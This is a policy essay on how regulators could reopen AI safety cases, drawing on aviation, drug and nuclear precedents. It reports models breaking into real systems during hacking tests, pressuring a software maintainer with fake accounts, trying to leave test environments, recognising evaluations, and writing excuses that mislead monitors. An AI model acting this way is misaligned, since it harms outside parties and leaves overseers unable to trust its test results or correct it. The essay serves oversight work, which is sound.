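The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, so it could bring back natalizumab for the patients whose likely benefit justified the risk. A general-purpose model may help one person write software and another plan an attack, and the people who benefit are often not the ones at risk. This makes it harder to reopen a safety case, because a regulator has no obvious benefit to weigh against a newly discovered harm.

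Aviation offers a partial answer to the problem of AI models having many uses, since the FAA can find an aircraft unsafe regardless of why passengers are flying. A safety case for AI could likewise cover a few severe harms, such as Amodei's four risks, whatever people use the model for. The FDA also has less control over how drugs are used than it appears to, because doctors can prescribe a drug for purposes that aren't on its label.

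Harm from AI models is also hard to count. The FAA's risk formula requires the number of failures and the number of hours flown. For AI, the equivalent of hours flown might be conversations, completed tasks or hours of unsupervised work, and each would give a different rate. The number of failures depends on what developers choose to report. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026), OpenAI set its own disclosure rules and released six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Another company with different rules might report two incidents or 60 for models that behave the same way.

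This weakens the precedent of fleet-risk calculations, but providers of hosted models could eventually count incidents better than drug regulators do, because a provider can keep a record of every conversation, while the FDA has no record of every dose. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents, a first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The transcripts included tests, training and other internal work, so the search did not measure harm to the public. Searching customers' conversations in the same way would raise serious privacy questions. Someone outside the company would also have to check the method, because Anthropic's earlier and narrower search had missed an incident.

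### Attackers who read the warning

Publishing a jailbreak can immediately make it more dangerous, because other people can copy the method, whereas metal fatigue doesn't get worse when the FAA describes it in a directive. The practice of telling the public exactly what is wrong is therefore a weaker precedent for AI. Estimates of future harm are also less reliable if they are based on how often people misused the model before the announcement.

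A regulator can still share the details with those who need them. After an incident involving Mythos 5 in July 2026, UK AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers at both organisations read the full transcripts, while a larger group read redacted versions. UK AISI also gave METR access for an independent review and published its main findings. This took more effort than publishing everything or nothing, but it let outsiders check the reasoning without giving attackers instructions. The government gave Anthropic far less information when it ordered the June withdrawal.

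### Models that detect a test

Whenever regulators use a test to decide whether a product can return to service, they assume that being tested doesn't change how the product behaves. This is true of a steel sample, which doesn't become tougher because it is in a laboratory. The July incident is the best evidence so far that regulators can't assume the same of AI models.

UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. For the test, UK AISI left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's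 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when they let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 edits, so a regulator who had only questioned the model would have been wrong about what it would do. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

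The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
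| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Järviniemi and colleagues could not establish whether Anthropic's newer models look much safer than Mythos 5 on these figures because they had improved or because they had noticed the test. The newer models were much more likely to recognise that the exercise might be a test of alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. GPT-5.5's zero is not very reassuring either, because the model might attack more often if it met fewer obstacles.

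The 32% figure for GPT-6 Astra has a different problem. In 89% of runs, the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful on the real internet, so the figure could be too high.

A model's ability to detect tests affects the decision to return it to use more than the decision to restrict it. If a developer retrains a model after an incident and the model then passes the test, either the flaw has gone or the model has learned to recognise the test. Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use. A regulator could follow this advice by restricting a model based on a failed test but requiring more than a passed test before lifting the restriction.

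The additional evidence could come from monitoring the model in real use, where its behaviour counts whether or not it suspects a test. But monitoring can also fail, because a model's bad arguments can mislead the monitor. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with such arguments. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though a human who used such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident in Anthropic's own testing, in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning would have justified it.

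These results come only from hacking exercises and rely heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning. They don't establish how often a model would hide a flaw in other kinds of work, but they do show that a clean test result can't be trusted as much for an AI model as for a battery.

### From a test result to behaviour in use

Even if a model didn't notice it was being tested, someone would still have to work out what the result meant for millions of real tasks. At Doel 3, Electrabel had a formula for calculating how radiation changed the steel's brittleness. Drug regulators have studied liver damage for decades and know roughly how it develops. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet assign probabilities to the main harms from AI, or even list them all. They compare AI tests to the stress tests that banks underwent before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall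 in house prices.

Without such a theory, the FAA's risk thresholds are hard to copy. A new finding might mean that a catastrophe is twice as likely as previously thought, or a hundred times as likely, and two competent reviewers could disagree about which. This makes a safety case harder to reopen, because the developer can always argue that a bad test result means little in practice.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues, following the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator required companies to produce evidence before selling them. AI developers might likewise produce better science if their sales depended on it. The argument about incentives is persuasive, but researchers in drug trials could count deaths among patients without understanding how the drug caused them, whereas nobody can run a trial that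 waits for an AI catastrophe.

A more immediate answer might be to follow Electrabel, which assumed that its Belgian reactor vessels shared a weakness it could not explain. A developer could assume that its model will sometimes behave as badly in use as it did in its worst test, and limit the model's access to other systems so it couldn't do much damage.

### Product lives of months

Nuclear plants have a full review about every ten years, and the FDA took four years to withdraw Makena after its second trial failed. Many AI models will have a successor long before a procedure that long could finish. UK AISI detected the Mythos 5 incident on 28 July 2026 and published its investigation on 23 October, fast by the standards of the older regimes. By then, AISI could already include newer Anthropic models in its tests.

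AI models are replaced quickly, which makes some decisions to withdraw them easier. If a better model is about to replace the one in doubt, users lose little when the developer withdraws it, just as most patients on rofecoxib could have taken another painkiller. But the next model is not necessarily safer. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

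A regulator could attach a finding to the flaw instead of the model version. A developer that retired a model during an investigation would then still have to show that its successor didn't have the same problem. FAA engineers already check whether other products share a hazard when they receive a report of a defect.

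## Which triggers carry over to AI models

A trigger works only if someone can tell that it has gone off and someone is obliged to act. An AI developer can easily arrange this with a review date. It is harder with an incident, which someone first has to notice, and hardest with a numerical limit on the risk of serious harm.

### A scheduled review

A scheduled review suits a product that changes gradually, provided reviewers can finish one review well before the next is due. Ten years, the usual interval between periodic safety reviews of nuclear plants, is a quarter of a 40-year plant licence. For a model that is on sale for 12 months, the same share is three months:

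10 ÷ 40 × 12 months = 3 months

The review would also have to be shorter. The IAEA allows up to three years for a nuclear review, which scales down to about four weeks. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took three months, so the next review would have been due as soon as that one ended.

This scaling is only a rough guide, because the IAEA chose ten years based on how much tends to change around a plant in that time, not as a share of the plant's life. A model's parameters don't corrode, but the number of people using it, their skill and the tools they connect to it do change, and not on a regular schedule. Airworthiness directives deal with a similar problem by setting some deadlines in flights instead of dates.

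For a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, the trigger would be better measured in capability gains. Buhl and colleagues gave their hypothetical developer a trigger of this kind. But it requires a test that is still hard enough to measure the model's abilities, and even some of METR's hardest tasks could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's.

Volume of use would be a better trigger for rare failures, since ten times as many sessions give a rare failure ten times as many chances. A provider could hold a review each time the total number of sessions doubled. Reviews would then be frequent for a new model and less frequent later, like the safety reports on new drugs in Europe. But this rule would not trigger a review if someone published a jailbreak during a month of low use.

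The safest rule is probably to hold a review after a set gain in capability, after a set volume of use or on a set date, whichever comes first. Scheduled reviews are better for checking the company than for checking the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. It also recommends reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. It warns that an auditor's conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

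A regular review of a company might find problems like those in Anthropic's training tasks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic was creating these tasks faster than it could check them. In April the company froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as rewarding the model for cheating. Periodic safety reviews are meant to find problems that build up gradually like this. Anthropic had no fixed date for such a check and did one only when its system was under strain.

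### Mandatory incident reports

Incident reporting depends on someone noticing the incident, a rule that makes it reportable, and a reporter who doesn't have too much to lose. Four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 show that AI incident reporting is far from meeting all three conditions. In each case, a model was in a hacking exercise that required it to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and it broke into real outside systems.

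A reporting deadline would have made little difference to the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, because nobody noticed them for months. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. The two victims it managed to reach had not detected anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

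The law might not have required a report anyway. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the existing rules. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident in the definition require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. New York has adopted the same definition. Anthropic reported no injuries and found no attempt to hide evidence, so the break-ins probably did not qualify.

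The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The European Commission expected this duty to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Commission's draft guidance does not cover this duty, as the law firm Freshfields points out. Under a voluntary code, these developers should track, document and report such incidents throughout a model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

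Aircraft manufacturers have to report some defects before they cause any harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI, and listed several other gaps:

- Some definitions of an incident include events that nearly caused harm, while others require actual harm.
- Nobody has settled whether repeated failures count as one incident or many, or how to count harm spread thinly across many people. One of Anthropic's models attacked the same company in four separate runs, which the company counted as one incident.
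- Evidence of a single incident may be divided among the developer, a cloud provider and the company that built the application.
- Official forms ask when an incident ended without specifying whether that means when the harm stopped or when someone fixed the system.

Better automatic monitoring would not solve all of this. In a study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest.

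Several proposals would protect people who report AI incidents, as aviation protects people who report safety problems. In a 2026 article that Ansari summarises, Michael Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU should separate AI incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigators. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes this separation in European aviation, where investigators may use what they collect after a major accident only to improve safety, not to punish people or support legal claims. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that the AI Act follow the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details and avoid punishing the person who reports. In the United States, NASA collects confidential safety reports for the FAA, an arrangement that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offers as a model.

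These protections would work well for an engineer who reports a mistake at an AI company, but less well for the company. Removing names can protect one pilot among many thousands, but there are so few leading AI developers that a detailed report of a model uploading malware could identify the company almost at once. Confidentiality could also hurt the victims, since at least two of the companies affected by Anthropic's incidents learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic told them. A confidential scheme would therefore need a separate duty to notify anyone harmed.

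A fixed list of reportable events, like the one for aircraft manufacturers, would also soon have gaps. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that new capabilities can emerge after release and cause kinds of incident nobody anticipated.

Reports are also of limited use if nobody investigates them. Public databases of AI incidents lack the investigators that aviation has, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The nearest equivalent for the break-ins was METR. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, but that access depended on a contract with the company METR was investigating.

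### Statistical signals

A statistical signal requires a reliable count of bad events and something to compare it with. The provider of a hosted model can calculate actual rates, so it doesn't need the reporting ratios that drug regulators use.

It can also detect small changes. Suppose an update raises the share of a coding model's pieces of code that contain a security flaw from 1% to 1.2% (the figures are invented). If the provider checked a million pieces before the update and a million after, it would expect to find 10,000 flawed pieces and then 12,000. That difference is far too large to be due to chance.

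Bad actions are harder to count when another AI model has to identify them, because excuses can mislead it. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 break-in, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the written reasoning included, but about half without it. Drug reports are biased too, but an AI model's own writing can bias the count. A model that writes convincing excuses could therefore look safer in the statistics than one that behaves identically without them.

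Early counts can also be higher for the model that later behaves better. In about 0.21% of episodes of certain simulated computer tasks late in training, Opus 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts as harmless because the task was simulated. The rate for Mythos 5 was 0.14%, but Mythos 5 behaved far worse when Anthropic later recreated the break-ins. Statistical signals are thus most promising for common harms that a person or program can recognise reliably, such as flawed code. For open-weight models, regulators would again have to compare reports, because nobody has a full count of use.

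### A limit written into the case

The obvious AI equivalent of the crack limit at Hunterston B is a limit on expected harm, like the guideline in the FAA's TARAM method. In this invented example, people run a billion agent sessions a month, meaning sessions in which a model carries out tasks on its own. The model takes a bad action in one of every 10 million sessions, and each bad action has a 1% chance of causing serious harm:

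1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 0.01 = 1 serious harm a month

Now suppose that the developer knows the rate of bad actions only to within a factor of 100 either way:

| Rate of bad actions | Bad actions a month | Serious harms a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion sessions | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 million sessions | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 sessions | 10,000 | 100 |

At the low end, the model would cause one serious harm in about eight years, long after it had been replaced, and at the high end more than three a day. If the safety case set a limit of one serious harm every ten months, nobody could tell whether the model was well within it or a thousand times over it. The developer could claim to be under the limit by choosing a low estimate. A regulator that always used the high estimate would have to reopen nearly every case immediately, so it could no longer use the limit to tell dangerous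 models from safe ones.

Measured rates of bad behaviour can differ by a factor of 100 or more between tests. When Anthropic recreated the break-ins in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In its first search of real test transcripts, the company found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The two figures measure different things, and neither is a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic designed the simulation to provoke bad behaviour, and it doesn't know how often similar conditions arise once a model is deployed.

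The provider can narrow the range by checking sessions as people use the model. If the true rate is one in 10 million, checking 100 million sessions should turn up about ten bad actions, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a factor of two. This assumes that the monitor catches every bad action and that people keep using the model in the same way. The 1% chance of serious harm would remain a guess until some harm had occurred. A numerical limit is therefore more useful for bad actions, which the provider can count, than for catastrophes.

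A limit can also be a condition that is either true or false. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. Anthropic's hacking tests depended on the model having no internet access, which nobody was checking. Anthropic has since added a program that ends a test and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly gets online. A safety case for a released model could include similar conditions, for instance that the monitor is running or that the model has no access to bank accounts. If one failed, the developer would know which part of the argument to re-examine without first estimating the risk.

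### A defect in a related product

Under the FAA's two-part test for an airworthiness directive, one product must be unsafe and others of the same type design must be likely to share the problem. The four break-ins involved four different models:

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after trying repeatedly to abandon an impossible task | Treated the system as part of the exercise |
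| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and took user data | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

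Whether these incidents meet the first part of the test depends on what was defective. In July Anthropic thought they were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. On that view, the related products were other tests with the same misconfiguration. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and took harmful actions to finish a task. Anthropic's mistake in July was similar to that of the FAA officials who called the Lion Air crash a "one-off".

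These tests ran without Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic found that the safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. This is a good argument that the public product was safer than the tested one. But some of Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 without those safeguards, so the first part of the test is easier to meet for them. Mythos 5 also showed the flaw outside hacking, trying to get past the limits of its test environment in about 60% of runs on simulated software and data tasks.

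Identical copies of a model clearly meet the second part. It is harder to decide whether other models in the same family count as the same type design. Anthropic ran eight of its models through simulations of both problems:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
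| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

All eight models sometimes took severely harmful actions in the hacking exercise, which supports checking the whole family after one incident. But the rates range from 12% to 82%, and the two tests rank the models differently. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their rates may overstate the danger.

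Even models with a shared origin can behave differently. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain tasks that teach a model to respect limits, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and finished training it with more tasks of this kind. That copy was much less prone to biased reasoning than the released model.

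A regulator could therefore treat models with identical parameters as one type design, and assume that closely related models share a flaw until a test aimed at that flaw suggests otherwise. The FAA can also issue an airworthiness directive for a part used in several types of aircraft. A similar directive could cover less similar AI models, where the equivalent of a shared part might be a set of training data or tasks. But Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so a regulator would not yet know which data or tasks to name.

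This trigger has already worked between companies whose models have different designs. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's had an open connection. OpenAI's disclosure still led Anthropic to find its own incidents within three days, though no rule required it to look. When one developer reports a serious incident, a regulator could require all the others to look for their own, without first proving that their models share a defect.

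## Which responses carry over to AI models

The provider of a hosted model can warn users, switch off one of the model's tools or stop the model altogether, all within hours. Most of the responses that regulators use for aircraft and drugs therefore have an AI counterpart, at least while the model stays on the provider's servers:

| Established response | AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
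| Label change | Amended system card and a notice to users | Victims may not be users, so they never see the notice |
| Restricted distribution | Vetted access or disabled tools | Online identity is hard to check, and customers can add their own tools |
| Required study | Required evaluation with a deadline | The model may recognise the test |
| Airworthiness directive | Ordered fix with an interim limit | Nobody can specify retraining as exactly as a replacement part |
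| Grounding | Suspension of a hosted model | Products that other companies built on the model stop too |
| Withdrawal | Retirement | The successor may have the same flaw |

### Warnings to users

In a system card, a developer describes a model's abilities, test results and known risks. California already requires something similar, a transparency report that a developer must publish before it releases or modifies a frontier model, according to Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law?* This would cover a retrained model, but it doesn't obviously cover a new finding about an unchanged model, and new findings about an unchanged drug are the usual reason for changing its label.

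Even a timely and accurate notice to users would probably do little. Cisapride's boxed warning barely reduced its dangerous use, although doctors and pharmacists are trained to check labels. Most people who use an AI model have no professional checking for them. Someone who wants help with an attack won't be put off by a warning and may even learn from it. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted in July was not using the model, so a notice to users would not have reached them. An agent can also take hundreds of steps unsupervised, and even a user who has read the notice can't intervene in steps they don't see.

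A provider can also put the warning in the model's instructions. Telling Mythos 5 not to attack prevented most of its attacks in replays of the July incident. Few drug warnings have had such a large effect, but far too many attacks remained.

Notices are most useful to companies that build products on the model, because they can disconnect a tool or require an employee to approve certain actions. Notices to these companies should specify what to change and by when.

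### Restrictions enforced in software

The FDA's restricted drug programmes depend on thousands of doctors and pharmacists following the rules. An AI provider can apply a restriction, such as stopping a model from running commands, to every request on its servers without relying on customers to comply.

But the provider controls only the tools it supplies. A customer can write a program that emails the model's text output or runs it as a command. The provider could forbid this in its terms of use, but it would then depend on customers to comply, much as the FDA depends on pharmacies.

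Vetted access has a different weakness, because the provider has to know who its users are. Even if it could check their identities, it would have to guess at their intentions, and someone could steal an approved user's account.

Filters that look for dangerous requests avoid the identity problem but also block many harmless requests. Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would stop 990 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. It would probably block many requests from security researchers and biologists, because their ordinary work resembles an attacker's. Ten dangerous requests would still get through, and more would if attackers rephrased the ones that failed.

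If a harm requires a particular tool, disabling that tool is usually more dependable than filtering requests. Disabling tools does little to stop a model from giving dangerous advice in plain text.

### Evaluations with a deadline

The provider of a hosted model could complete some required studies much faster than a drug company. It could randomly assign coding sessions to the current version or a modified one and, within days, compare the share of flawed code each produced. The FDA waited seven years for the evidence that let it remove varenicline's boxed warning.

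Choosing the evaluator is harder. California's expert advisers suggest that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting AI companies hire their own, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, the article reports. Having officials assign the work would reduce that pressure, but the state would need staff who can tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

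The order should also specify what happens if the evaluation is late, for instance that the model loses access to a tool until the results arrive. Otherwise a developer could keep selling the model until its successor is ready and never finish the evaluation.

### An invented directive

Heron 3 is a fictional coding agent that people use through its provider's servers. A directive for it might read:

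| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | Heron 3.0 and 3.1, wherever they can run commands. Heron 3 Mini, a smaller model trained on Heron 3.1's outputs, is included until a test aimed at this defect shows that it is free of it. |
| Unsafe condition | When a task is blocked, the agent sometimes uses passwords it finds in files to enter systems its user has no right to enter. The provider confirmed 12 cases in 6 million sessions. |
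| Interim limit | Within 24 hours, the provider must block the agent's connections to any system the user has not listed, and record each attempt. Use without commands may continue. |
| Fix | The provider must change the agent so that it stops and asks the user when it lacks permission. |
| Deadline | 60 days. After that, unfixed versions may not run commands at all. |
| Alternative means of compliance | A customer may ask to use another safeguard, such as a machine with no outside connection, if an independent assessor confirms that it protects other systems equally well. |
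| Test for release | The fixed version must complete 6 million ordinary sessions, with the block still on, without trying to use a password it found to enter an unlisted system. It must also pass the provider's earlier safety tests again. |

The original defect appeared about once in 500,000 sessions. If the fix had done nothing, the provider would expect 12 attempts during the release test, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 160,000. By the rule of three, a test with no attempts would rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above 1 in 2 million. At 200,000 sessions a day, the test would take 30 days, which leaves 30 days for the retraining.

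The test uses real work because a model may behave better when it recognises an evaluation. The block makes this reasonably safe, since an attempted break-in would fail. The block also records attempted connections, so the evidence doesn't depend on the model's own account. People would still have to separate attempted break-ins from harmless attempts, such as downloading a software library, and the model might behave differently once it noticed the block.

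A rate of 1 in 2 million could still mean an attempt every ten days. The regulator might therefore keep the block for customers whose systems connect to hospitals or power stations, and lift it for everyone else.

The FAA can often require a specific part or repair, but nobody knows exactly which change to a model's training will remove an unwanted behavior. The directive for Heron 3 therefore specifies the result and relies heavily on the release test. Retraining could also damage something else, so the earlier tests have to be repeated. If an older version lacked the defect, the provider could go back to it, as Airbus did with the A320's software.

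Attackers can also learn from the directive that the agent looks for passwords in files. The regulator could publish a vaguer description of the unsafe condition and send the details only to the provider, affected customers and assessors.

### The cost of stopping a model

Suspending a hosted model is technically simple, but even a short suspension has drawbacks. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* explains that the easiest method is to disconnect users from the data centre.

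Airlines ground aircraft between flights, but a model may be partway through thousands of tasks when the order to stop arrives. If it is moving a company's records to a new database, a sudden stop could leave them split between the old database and the new one. Unless the danger is immediate, the provider should first refuse new tasks and let current ones finish. Britain and Canada similarly distinguished between new and existing patients for the drug Tavneos.

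If a regulator suspended a model, many users would move to an older one, which may be worse in other ways. In Anthropic's simulations, the older Sonnet 4.6 did much less harm than Mythos 5 in hacking exercises but tried to leave its test environment somewhat more often. If users moved to Sonnet 4.6, suspending Mythos 5 for breaking into other systems would probably reduce the danger, but suspending it for trying to escape test environments could make that problem slightly worse. The regulator therefore has to compare the suspended model with whatever people will use instead, including competitors' models and open-weight ones.

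Companies that build on a model can be hurt even if they did nothing wrong. The technology writer Alex Goryachev points out that these companies can switch off only their own connection to the model and cannot control the provider's decision. They can reduce the damage by testing a second model in advance, although a small company may struggle to pay for that and the second model may need different instructions. Regulators could help by ordering the narrowest limit that removes the hazard. Under such a limit in the Heron 3 case, a company that uses the agent only to explain code would notice no change.

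When either an interim limit or a suspension would work, these drawbacks favor the limit. They are still a weak reason to leave a dangerous model running, because the people it harms may not benefit from it at all.

Retiring a model is the counterpart of withdrawing a drug, and for most users it only means switching models sooner than they otherwise would. The provider should still keep a secure copy of the retired model. UK AISI's researchers could replay the July incident only because they could still run Mythos 5, and investigators may need to do the same when its successor misbehaves.

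### Open-weight models

Responses that depend on the provider's servers do not work for copies on other people's machines. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht argues that the US government accepted the release of Fable 5 because Anthropic had demonstrated classifiers that made the model refuse dangerous requests. People can train such safeguards out of an open-weight model. A remote shutdown command would not solve this, because it would work only on machines that it could reach and whose users had not disabled it.

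Airworthiness directives carry over partly to open-weight models because they bind aircraft operators as well as manufacturers. A regulator could order businesses that use an open-weight model to disconnect certain tools or install a corrected version. It could also order cloud companies and download sites to stop offering the old version. These orders would reduce accidents at companies that obey the law, which may account for much of the model's use.

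These responses would do almost nothing against a criminal with a private copy. Once such a copy exists, the useful responses are outside the model, such as repairing the software flaws it can exploit. To give defenders time to do this, the developer has to warn them before it publishes the weights.

### Who could order these steps

On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let California order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI system in an emergency. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them with advice from four outside experts. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain such a system, and that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut them down. Companies would also need independently verified plans for containing risks, including by shutting down their models (Governor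 of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

This would go well beyond current state law. Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut down models they control. Its successor, SB 53, included a shutdown provision in its July 2025 version, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as "a disclosure requirement only". The new recommendations are not yet a bill. Legislators return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law".

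Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the federal SAFE AI Act a day after Newsom's announcement. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with civil penalties and due process. States could adopt stronger protections. The sponsors were still asking for comments and had not introduced a bill.

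The third proposal comes from a company it would regulate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing ever more capable successors), and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei opposes a general pause. None of the five principles is specifically an emergency power over a model already in use. Amodei's June proposal to let the government block or reverse a release comes closer, though he also warned against overly broad regulatory power.

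The EU already has a power of this kind. According to Goryachev, the European Commission's AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market.

### Undefined triggers and unchecked power

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk managers, objects that officials would have to judge under pressure, perhaps with poor evidence, what counts as an "emergency" or a "serious and immediate danger". It also warns that a shutdown order is of little use if nobody has tested the procedure or worked out which other systems would fail. California's proposed demonstrations would address at least part of the shutdown problem.

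Two bills from July define the trigger more precisely. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop a model. According to FindLaw, the grounds include ten or more deaths, more than $100 million in damage, and a finding that the system is concealing its abilities or evading a shutdown. Deaths are easy to count, but an order based on them would come too late to prevent them. A finding of concealment could let officials act earlier, but they would have to base it on tests that a capable model might recognise as tests.

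The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on outside verifiers. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. This gives a named person a duty to act, unlike the broad phrases in the November proposals. But the developer hires the verifier, and three days is a long time when a flaw could affect every copy of the model at once. Neither bill had become law by late November.

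A regulator may not need a precise threshold, since the FAA grounds aircraft types without one. But the FAA has to describe the unsafe condition, and a court can review its order. An AI regulator could use similarly broad language if it were subject to similar requirements.

Other critics worry more about the government's motives than its definitions. Juan Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression. Similarly, the James Madison Institute argues that officials who must approve a model before release can extract concessions because they can hold up the company's revenue, and that a condition about cyber weapons could become a condition about what a model may output. A power to suspend a model already on sale would give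 officials similar leverage, because the company would lose revenue every day of the suspension.

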